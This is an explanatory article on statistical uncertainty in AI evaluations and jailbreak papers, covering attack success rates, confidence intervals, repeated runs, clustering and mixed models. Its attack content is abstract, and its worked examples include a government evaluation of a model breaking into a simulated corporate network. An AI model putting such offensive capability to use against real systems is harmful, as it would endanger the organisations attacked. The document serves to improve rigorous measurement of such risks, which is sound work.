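# Statistical reporting and uncertainty in AI evaluation and attack papers

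## What does a reported success rate measure, and why is it uncertain?

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a list of inputs, label each output and summarise the labels as a number. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written prompt, and the number is usually a percentage, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or coding problems it solved. Papers that attack AI systems report the same kind of number. Researchers take requests that a developer has trained a model to refuse, try a method of getting round the refusal (a "jailbreak"), and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test prompts on which the attack succeeded under a stated counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists the claims that people base on such rates, all of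 which go beyond the prompts in the test: that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a defence has worked, and that a new attack beats the old ones.

### The parts of a success rate

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 45 of 50 harmful prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. That rate depends on how the test was run. Someone wrote the 50 prompts or picked them from a larger set. The researchers tested one version of one model and chose settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), and the maximum reply length. A judge then labeled each reply a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for telltale phrases, or another language model. Finally, a counting rule turned the labels into one verdict per prompt. The researchers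 might have made one attempt per prompt, or made several and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the reply as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is the settings. The judge is a function J that takes the reply and the prompt and returns 0 or 1. The notation is useful mainly as a reminder of how much a bare "90%" leaves out. The same model can get a different rate on the same 50 prompts if φ, J or the counting rule changes.

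### Estimate and estimand

The statement that the judge marked 45 of 50 attacks as successful describes those 50 outcomes without uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when someone uses them to draw conclusions about prompts that nobody tried. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Both percentages are facts about the patients who enrolled, but a doctor wants to know about future patients.

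A study's estimand is the quantity it is trying to learn, and its estimate is the number it computes from its sample. In an attack paper, the estimate is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues call the estimand the attack success probability, and they argue that a study must specify three things to define it: which replies count as undesirable behaviour, which population of harmful goals the prompts represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They criticize many studies for skipping this step and going directly from a vague term such as "safety" to a table of rates.

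An estimate can miss the estimand because it depends on which questions the evaluation happens to include. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives this explanation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and most later work on language models starts from it. He treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The researcher wants the average score over that whole population, but a different draw would have given a different score. Anthropic's plain-language companion to the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this the "luck of the draw".

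With 50 prompts, the luck of the draw can change the score considerably. An attack whose true success rate over the whole population is 90% would score exactly 45 out of 50 in fewer than one draw in five. In about 97% of draws it would score from 41 to 49, so honest papers testing the same attack on the same model could report 82% or 98%.

### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

The standard error measures this scatter as the standard deviation that an estimate would show over repeated samples. For a simple success rate, Miller estimates it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. For 45 successes out of 50 prompts, that is 4.2 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error to 2.1 points takes four times as many prompts, or 200.

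A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The most common method extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured rate, which here gives roughly 82% to 98%. This method is least reliable with few prompts and rates close to 0 or 100%.

The "95%" in "95% confidence interval" describes how often the method works. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, with 50 fresh prompts each time and an interval computed each time by a sound method, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. It does not follow that there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 82% and 98%. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains that the definition treats the interval as random and the true value as fixed, so once the interval has been computed, it either contains the true rate or doesn't, and nothing random is left for a probability to describe.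 *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this misreading to a confusion between what one knows before seeing the data (this method usually works) and what one knows afterwards. The interval is also not a forecast of the next paper's result, because that result will have its own sampling error.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies with thousands of participants, found that such misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A Bayesian credible interval does give a probability statement about the true rate, but computing one requires a prior, which is an assumption made before the data arrive about how plausible each possible rate is.

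A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, and it can differ from the stated confidence level. Nobody can measure coverage on a real benchmark, because the true value is unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, therefore simulated 80,000 small evaluations with true rates they had set, computed intervals for each and counted how many contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors had 92.5% coverage instead of the intended 95%.

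### These 50 prompts, or all the prompts like them?

Evaluators can choose whether to assume Miller's super-population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Both have the same natural estimate, 45 out of 50, but different uncertainty.

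A formula of Miller's shows why. He splits the score on each question into the average that the model would get if it answered that question endlessly, x, and a random remainder that changes from one answer to the next, with variance σ². The variance of the overall rate, which is the square of its standard error, is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ from one another and E[σ²] is the average randomness in the answers to a single question. An evaluator who cares about the wider population has to include both terms. For one who cares only about these 50 prompts there was no draw, so Var(x) drops out and only the randomness of the answers remains.

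How much this matters depends on the make-up of the 90%. The table shows this for three hypothetical models with one attempt per prompt, assuming the wider population has the same mix of prompts as the 50.

| How the attack fares on the 50 prompts | Standard error for these 50 prompts | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every prompt | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
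| Certain success on 40, even odds on the other 10 | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Certain success on 45, certain failure on 5 | 0 | 4.2 points |

The model that always succeeds on 45 prompts and always fails on 5 would score exactly 90% again on a second run of the same prompts, and the evaluator would learn nothing more about prompts outside the set. A single run cannot distinguish the three models, since each can succeed on 45 of the 50 prompts. Repeated runs can, and they also reduce the error from random answers. For the model with even odds on ten prompts, averaging over ten attempts per prompt would cut the standard error for the fixed set from 3.2 points to 1.0, but the standard error for the population only from 4.2 to 3.0.

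Similar average attack success rates (ASRs) can come from quite different success probabilities on individual prompts. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average single-attempt ASR stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied as the temperature rose.

The consequences show up in NIST's own data, which cover 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, illustrates them with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual calculation, a simple average with the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself and yet not differ significantly over the wider population.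 (Keller and colleagues also recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question, as a way to narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy.)

Treating the test set as fixed is sometimes legitimate. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on using language models to screen papers for literature reviews, describes the extreme case, in which an evaluator has the true and predicted labels for every abstract in a review. Those abstracts are the complete population, so sampling error has no meaning. The recommendations still allow for intervals when the question is whether one model is better in general, or how inconsistent a model is from run to run. Attack papers rarely test the complete population. A claim that a model "is vulnerable" to an attack concerns requests that other people will make later in other words, so the wider interval is normally the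 relevant one, and a paper whose claim covers only its own 50 prompts should say so.

### Sampling error and bias

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the variation that comes from drawing these prompts and answers rather than others. An interval describes only this error, not bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction every time and which more data will not remove.

Suppose 5 of the 45 successes are false because the judge passed replies that look compliant but contain nothing harmful. The correct rate on the 50 prompts is then 80%. If the researchers run 5,000 prompts with the same judge and the same proportion of false successes, they get 90% again, with an interval of about 89% to 91%. The larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong rate, so the result looks more certain than it did with 50 prompts, and the interval no longer comes near 80%.

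Judges are one source of bias among several. The prompts may be easier or cruder than the requests they represent, or the settings may differ from those that real users meet. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are more concerned with this kind of error than with sampling variation, add that a study can go wrong before measuring anything, by defining its target badly. Researchers could define undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", measure it almost perfectly, and learn nothing about safety.

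### How often papers report any of this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the usual citation for the finding that only 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. The paper doesn't give a count, but the percentage corresponds to about 71 papers. The 445 were selected from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked the remaining papers by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially modified an old one.

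*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites the 16% figure as the share of papers that "report any statistics". That description is too broad, because an average is a statistic and nearly every benchmark paper reports one. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of answers on average, but the table of agreement by question has no entry for the question about statistics. The figure could easily be off by a few points, though the true share would be a majority only if a great many papers were miscoded. The sample consists of benchmark papers from academic conferences, so it leaves out evaluations that AI companies release without peer review, and it does not single out attack papers.

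Bean and colleagues also asked how benchmark authors had chosen their items, which tests Miller's assumption that items are drawn at random. Only 17.1% had used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% had used only data that were easy to get. Reviewers agreed poorly on this question, so these numbers are rough. Still, the assumption seems false for most benchmarks, so an interval for generalized accuracy is best read as the minimum uncertainty, which would remain even if the prompts were as good as a random sample.

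The survey covers articles only up to 2024, and Miller's paper came out in November of that year, so the 16% reflects practice before his paper could have changed it. Bowyer and colleagues cite earlier calls for statistical rigour, from as early as 2018, but Miller set out a whole framework for treating evaluations as experiments, from the standard error of one score to the number of questions a comparison needs. In 2025 Bowyer and colleagues argued that the formulas he recommends understate the uncertainty on sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. NIST's report, which distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, followed in February 2026. In September 2026 Arawjo still found virtually no guidance on which intervals and tests to use with fewer than 100 items, and warned that researchers were publishing significance tests run directly on model judges' scores.

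## Which interval should accompany a single success rate?

For a success rate from fewer than a few hundred prompts, the Wilson interval is the best default. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, becomes unreliable when the prompts are few or the rate is close to 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval stays reliable in those cases and needs only the same two inputs, the number of successes and the number of prompts.

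### The normal approximation

The usual interval rests on the central limit theorem. The average of many independent outcomes varies from sample to sample along a normal curve, even when each outcome is only a 0 or a 1. With θ as the true success rate and p as the observed rate, the interval follows in three steps.

1. If each of n prompts succeeds independently with probability θ, then over repeated samples p has a mean of θ and a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n).
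2. When n is large, p is close to normal, so in about 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 of these standard deviations of θ.
3. Nobody knows θ, so the researcher puts p in its place under the square root. The interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 45 successes on 50 prompts this gives 82% to 98%.

Most of the problems come from using p in place of θ. An attack that succeeds on 49 of 50 prompts gets an interval of 94% to 102%. The upper limit also exceeds 100% with two or three failures in 50. With 50 successes or none, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width.

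The interval can also miss the true rate too often even when its limits look sensible. Suppose the true rate is 90% and many teams each test 50 fresh prompts. About 11% of the teams see 48, 49 or 50 successes. Their high observed rates give them small standard errors, so their intervals lie wholly above 90%. Another 1% see so few successes that their intervals lie wholly below it. The "95%" interval therefore covers the true rate only 88% of the time.

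### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps θ under the square root. It consists of every value of θ for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that belongs to that θ. The limits are therefore the two solutions of

(p − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This is a quadratic equation in θ, and solving it gives

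[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 successes in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%. Its centre is 87%, not the observed 90%. Adding two successes and two failures to the data would give about the same rate. This shift towards 50% keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and gives the interval some width even when every attempt fails. For the teams in the example above, the interval contains the true rate of 90% in 97% of samples.

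The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities and no normal curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 45 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which 45 or fewer would. With s successes, the limits are

lower = B(0.025; s, n − s + 1)

upper = B(0.975; s + 1, n − s)

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. (The Beta distribution is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1.) The method guarantees a coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and every sample size, as long as the outcomes are independent. The price is an interval that is usually wider than it needs to be.

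A Bayesian interval starts from a prior. The Beta-Bernoulli model with a uniform prior treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. After s successes in n attempts, the plausibility of each rate follows the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The four methods give these results:

| Method | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
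|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 81.7% to 98.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 78.6% to 95.6% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The last three intervals differ by about a point at most, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first. Clopper-Pearson suits a claim where the guarantee is worth some extra width, such as a developer's upper bound on how often a safeguard fails. The Bayesian interval suits a paper that makes a probability statement about the true rate or carries the uncertainty into a further calculation, but it depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested the uniform prior in cases where it is a poor match, for example because the true rates cluster around 83%. The intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of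 items grew.

All four methods treat the outcomes as independent, and several rewordings of one prompt are not.

### When an attack never succeeds

Papers that propose a defence often report that an attack succeeded on none of the test prompts. The normal approximation then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work. With no successes, the upper Wilson limit reduces to z²/(n + z²), which is 7.1% for 50 prompts, so the result is compatible with an attack that succeeds about one time in 14. An upper limit below 1% would require about 380 prompts with no successes.

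A paper that reports only an upper bound should say whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, since both are legitimate. The 7.1% is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the top and comes to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 5.8% for 50 prompts, which is close to 3/n. The one-sided bound also avoids an oddity of the Bayesian interval in the table, whose lower limit of 0.05% rules out an attack that never works, even though the data are consistent with one.

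The same reasoning applies in reverse to an attack that succeeds every time. The Wilson interval for 50 of 50 is 93% to 100%.

### How many prompts a given margin needs

Turning the normal formula round gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

A margin of 5 points either side of a rate of 50% requires 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 385 prompts. The normal approximation is safe here because the sample is large and the rate is far from 0% and 100%. A margin of 2.5 points requires a little over 1,500 prompts. With 50 prompts, the margin at a rate of 50% is about 14 points.

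Estimating a rate of 90% with a margin of 5 points takes only 139 prompts, because p(1 − p) is smaller than at 50%. Researchers planning a study rarely know the rate beforehand, so the safe assumption is 50%, which requires the most prompts.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with true rates across the whole range from 0 to 100%, not just the 90% in the example, and with sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the normal interval had a coverage of 92.5%, so it missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Its coverage was lower still on the smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated 95% coverage at every size, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

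The same failures occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-question tool-use test by the software company LangChain, in which models must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 100%, and others had zero width.

Miller's framework relies on the normal approximation, which does little harm on the large benchmarks he had in mind. With 4,500 correct answers to 5,000 questions, the normal and Wilson limits differ by about 0.03 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of items, but object that evaluators increasingly use small, specialised sets. MLE-bench, for instance, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and one edition of the AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems. Large benchmarks are also often divided into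 small sub-tasks. The 50 or 100 prompts in an attack paper are a small set too. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size above which the normal interval becomes safe, since that depends on the true rate. They recommend using a sounder method at every sample size, because it takes no extra effort and does no worse on large sets.

Arawjo ran a harsher test in September 2026. Its simulations used twelve true success rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within 10 percentage points of either end, and focused on sets of up to 100 items. The results below are for nominal 95% intervals.

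| Method | Coverage with 15 items | Average coverage | Worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The very low coverage figures come from true rates near 0% or 100%. With a true rate of 2% and 15 items, about three sets in four contain no successes, and the normal interval is then a single point at zero. The normal interval's coverage improves with more items, but it was still only 91.3% at 100 items. Wilson intervals were on average less than 3 points wider than normal ones, and the difference in coverage justifies this small increase in width.

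Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true rate. The normal interval did much better there, covering the true rate 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100. The choice of interval may therefore hardly matter for an ordinary benchmark score on 100 questions. It matters more when a paper reports that an attack nearly always works or that a defence nearly always holds, because those rates are close to 0% or 100%.

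Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, did about as well, and Arawjo passed over it only to stay within one school of statistics. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Bootstrap intervals and standard errors

Researchers often use the bootstrap because it seems to need no assumption about the shape of the data. They draw 50 outcomes at random, with replacement, from the 50 they observed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the success rate of this new set, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

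Bootstrapping a single success rate again uses the observed rate in place of the true one. Resampling from 45 successes and 5 failures is the same as simulating an attack whose true success rate is exactly 90%. The interval is usually 82% to 98%, like the normal one. If all 50 attempts failed, every resample also contains 50 failures, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely even with 10,000 resamples, so more computing does not help. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100 items.

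Some papers and company reports give a standard error instead of an interval, often as an error bar of plus or minus one standard error. For 45 successes out of 50, that bar runs from 86% to 94%, which looks far more precise than the Wilson interval of 79% to 96%. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post for practitioners, Arawjo points out that such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The 68% figure also assumes a normal distribution. With a true rate of 90% and 50 prompts, the bar captures the true rate only 63% of the time.

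Many published error bars also lack a clear label. Arawjo gives the example of Anthropic, which described the bars on some recent results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", leaving readers unsure whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. It is better to plot a 95% interval than a standard error, which can still go in a table. Printing the counts is best, because a reader who knows that an attack succeeded on 45 of 50 prompts can compute whichever interval they prefer.

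### Ten runs of a simulated cyberattack

Evaluations of AI agents often have very small samples because each attempt is long and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

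According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer saved version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one, so the observed rise from 30% to 60% does not establish that the success rate doubled. Ten attempts are fewer than the 15 that Arawjo's package requires, but the Wilson interval maintained its coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulated sets of ten, so it is a reasonable choice here.

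The two intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly. If chance alone had split the 9 successes between two groups of ten attempts, the split would have been at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too high in small samples, but a normal-approximation test also gives a p-value of about 0.18, well above the customary threshold of 0.05.

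With uniform priors on both success rates, there is still a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher one. The runs favour an improvement but leave its size very uncertain, and ten attempts per checkpoint are far too few to support the claim that the newer one is "twice as likely to succeed".

A success rate of zero also needs an interval. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the first test, completed none of its ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 28%. Some older models had only five attempts at the full token budget, so completing none is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. Completion counts alone therefore don't clearly separate Opus 4.6 from the earlier Mythos checkpoint. AISI also counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed, which gives more information than pass or fail. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The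 shaded band around each line in AISI's chart of those steps runs from the worst attempt to the best. It is not a confidence interval, and extra attempts can widen the band but not narrow it.

A single completed attempt is enough to show that Mythos Preview can finish "The Last Ones", so that claim needs no interval. The interval matters for claims about how often it would finish it.

Even then, the interval applies only to further attempts at the same range, with the same checkpoint, token budget and other settings. The newer checkpoint completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and two ranges are too few to estimate how much success varies between networks. Both ranges also lack features that real networks often have, such as people and software watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. For that reason, AISI says it cannot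 be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Readers should therefore not treat an interval of 31% to 83% as the newer checkpoint's chance of breaking into a company.

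## How should repeated runs and related prompts be counted?

Researchers might run each of 100 harmful prompts ten times and report an attack's success rate over 1,000 attempts. If they enter n = 1,000 in a formula for independent outcomes, their interval will be far too narrow for a claim about other prompts. An attack that worked on a prompt once will probably work on it again, so a second attempt provides less information than a new prompt would. A rewording of the same request also adds less information than a new request would. A sound analysis treats all results from one request, including its rewordings, as a cluster.

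### Ten runs of 100 prompts

When researchers run each of n prompts K times and average the results, Miller's formula for the variance of the overall rate becomes

SE² = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) is again the between-prompt variance and E[σ²] the within-prompt variance, which is the only part that extra runs shrink.

Suppose the mean success rate is 0.5, the between-prompt variance is 0.15 and the within-prompt variance is 0.10. The standard errors for the wider population of prompts are then:

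| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one run each | 5.0 points |
| 100 prompts, two runs each | 4.5 points |
| 100 prompts, ten runs each | 4.0 points |
| 100 prompts, unlimited runs | 3.9 points |
| 200 prompts, one run each | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 1.6 points |

Running each of the 100 prompts ten times reduces the standard error from 0.050 to 0.040. Reducing it to 0.016 would require 1,000 different prompts. A "95%" interval calculated with 0.016 would contain the population rate only about 56% of the time. For a claim about these 100 prompts alone, the standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 0.010.

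To get the correct standard error for the wider population, researchers average the ten results for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100. In the example, the averages have a variance of 0.15 + 0.10/10 = 0.16, so their standard deviation is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.04. To report the two parts of the variance separately, researchers can estimate the within-prompt variance from the scatter of the runs around each prompt's average. They can then subtract a tenth of it from the variance of the averages to estimate the between-prompt variance.

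Miller advises adding runs until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), after which more runs hardly help. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two runs instead of one cuts the variance of the overall rate by a third, and using six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In the example above, the largest possible reduction is 40%, and ten runs already achieve 36%.

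Lowering the temperature makes replies less random, but it does not replace repeated runs. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances instead run from 1/3 to 1, the average score also rises from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator has measured a different quantity.

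### Clustered standard errors

Many benchmarks contain related questions even when each question runs only once. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, repeats each problem in several languages. Attack papers often try several wordings of one harmful request. Miller's clustered standard error allows for such groups:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

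Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum adds up the products of the two items' deviations from s̄ for every pair of different items in the same cluster. A product is positive when both items score above the average or both score below it, so clusters whose items succeed or fail together increase the standard error. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

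Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for such calculations, cites the threefold figure as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's figure concerns different questions about a shared passage. Repeated runs can still have a similarly large effect. In the example of 100 prompts, the correct standard error is 2.5 times the one for 1,000 independent attempts.

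When a study both rewords requests and repeats runs, its results should be clustered by original request. Related results then fall in the same cluster, whether they share a wording or only a request. Clustering by wording would treat results from different wordings of the same request as independent.

### The design effect

For clusters of equal size, the clustered formula reduces to a multiplier. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two items in the same cluster, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With m items per cluster, each item has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds the intraclass correlation times the ordinary variance. The ordinary variance must therefore be multiplied by the design effect:

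design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent items would give the same precision. In the example of 100 prompts, each prompt is a cluster of ten runs and the intraclass correlation is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 attempts give the same precision as about 156 independent ones, and the standard error is again 4.0 points.

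On MGSM, which has 250 problems and 2,500 questions, Miller's ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as roughly 700 independent ones would have.

The effective sample size can also be used in the Wilson formula to get a rough interval for clustered data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 180 of 200 prompts. The prompts are 50 requests in four wordings each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, the effective sample size is 80, and the Wilson interval widens from 85–93% to 81–95%. Researchers should estimate the correlation from their own data, since it could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to near 1.

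Results on different benchmark items can be correlated even when no label marks the items as related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Some items remained correlated even after a statistical model accounted for the abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Clustered standard errors can correct only for dependence within groups that the researcher has identified.

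### Few clusters

The clustered standard error is a poor estimate when there are few clusters. With a single cluster, the formula gives exactly zero because the differences from the average cancel out. With a handful of clusters, the estimate depends on how much those particular clusters happened to differ.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated evaluations in which each cluster had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. On small data sets, intervals based on these standard errors contained the overall rate too rarely, as did the ordinary normal interval. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which assume independent items as the ordinary normal interval does, did not reach the right coverage either.

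Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with clusters built in had the right coverage at every sample size tested. The model starts with many candidate pairs, each with an overall rate and a degree of scatter between clusters, and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in every cluster. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted rates. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favours that analysis, so the simulations are stronger evidence that the clustered interval fails than that the Bayesian one works.

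### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) describes the related outcomes directly instead of correcting the standard error afterwards. Keller and colleagues use such models to estimate an underlying capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The simplest GLMM with those two parts is

Y_ijk ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = a_i − d_j

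d_j ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Its terms have the following meanings:

- Y_ijk is 1 if language model i succeeds on question j at attempt k, and 0 if it fails. "Bernoulli" means a single trial with success probability p_ij.
- log[p/(1 − p)] is the logit, which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 90% has a logit of about 2.2.
- a_i is the capability of language model i. It is a fixed effect, which means that the analysis estimates a separate value for each model and assumes nothing about how the values are distributed.
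- d_j is the difficulty of question j. It is a random effect, which means that the analysis treats the questions as draws from a larger population.
- τ is the standard deviation of difficulty in that population, on the logit scale.

All attempts at question j share the same d_j, so the GLMM does not treat ten runs of one question as ten separate questions. Item response theory, used in educational testing, has the same structure, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models.

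To get accuracy over the wider population, the analyst averages the success probability over the distribution of difficulties. If τ were 2, a model with a 90% chance of success on a question of average difficulty would score only about 80% overall, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can include more terms to represent other kinds of clusters. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) describes a test in which language models answered the same yes-or-no questions about each of 200 research papers. Its GLMM has fixed effects for the language model and the question, and a random effect for the research paper. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses random effects at two levels, for 428 test items and for the nine subtests that contain them. An attack paper could similarly use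 random effects for requests and for the different wordings of each request.

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on NIST's results for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, the GLMM's accuracy estimates were similar to the plain averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals for the wider population, averaging several trials per question gave the next narrowest, and the simple average gave the widest.

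The GLMMs also separated variance between questions from variance between repeated runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check. Performance on the table task varied more between questions, but less between runs of the same question, than performance on the logic task. Extra questions would therefore help more with the table task, and repeated runs would help more with the logic task.

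### When a mixed model is misspecified

NIST claims the extra precision only for GLMMs that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data. A GLMM that leaves out a relevant cluster will still produce an interval that is too narrow. For example, if it has a difficulty term for each wording but no term for the request they share, it treats four wordings of that request as independent.

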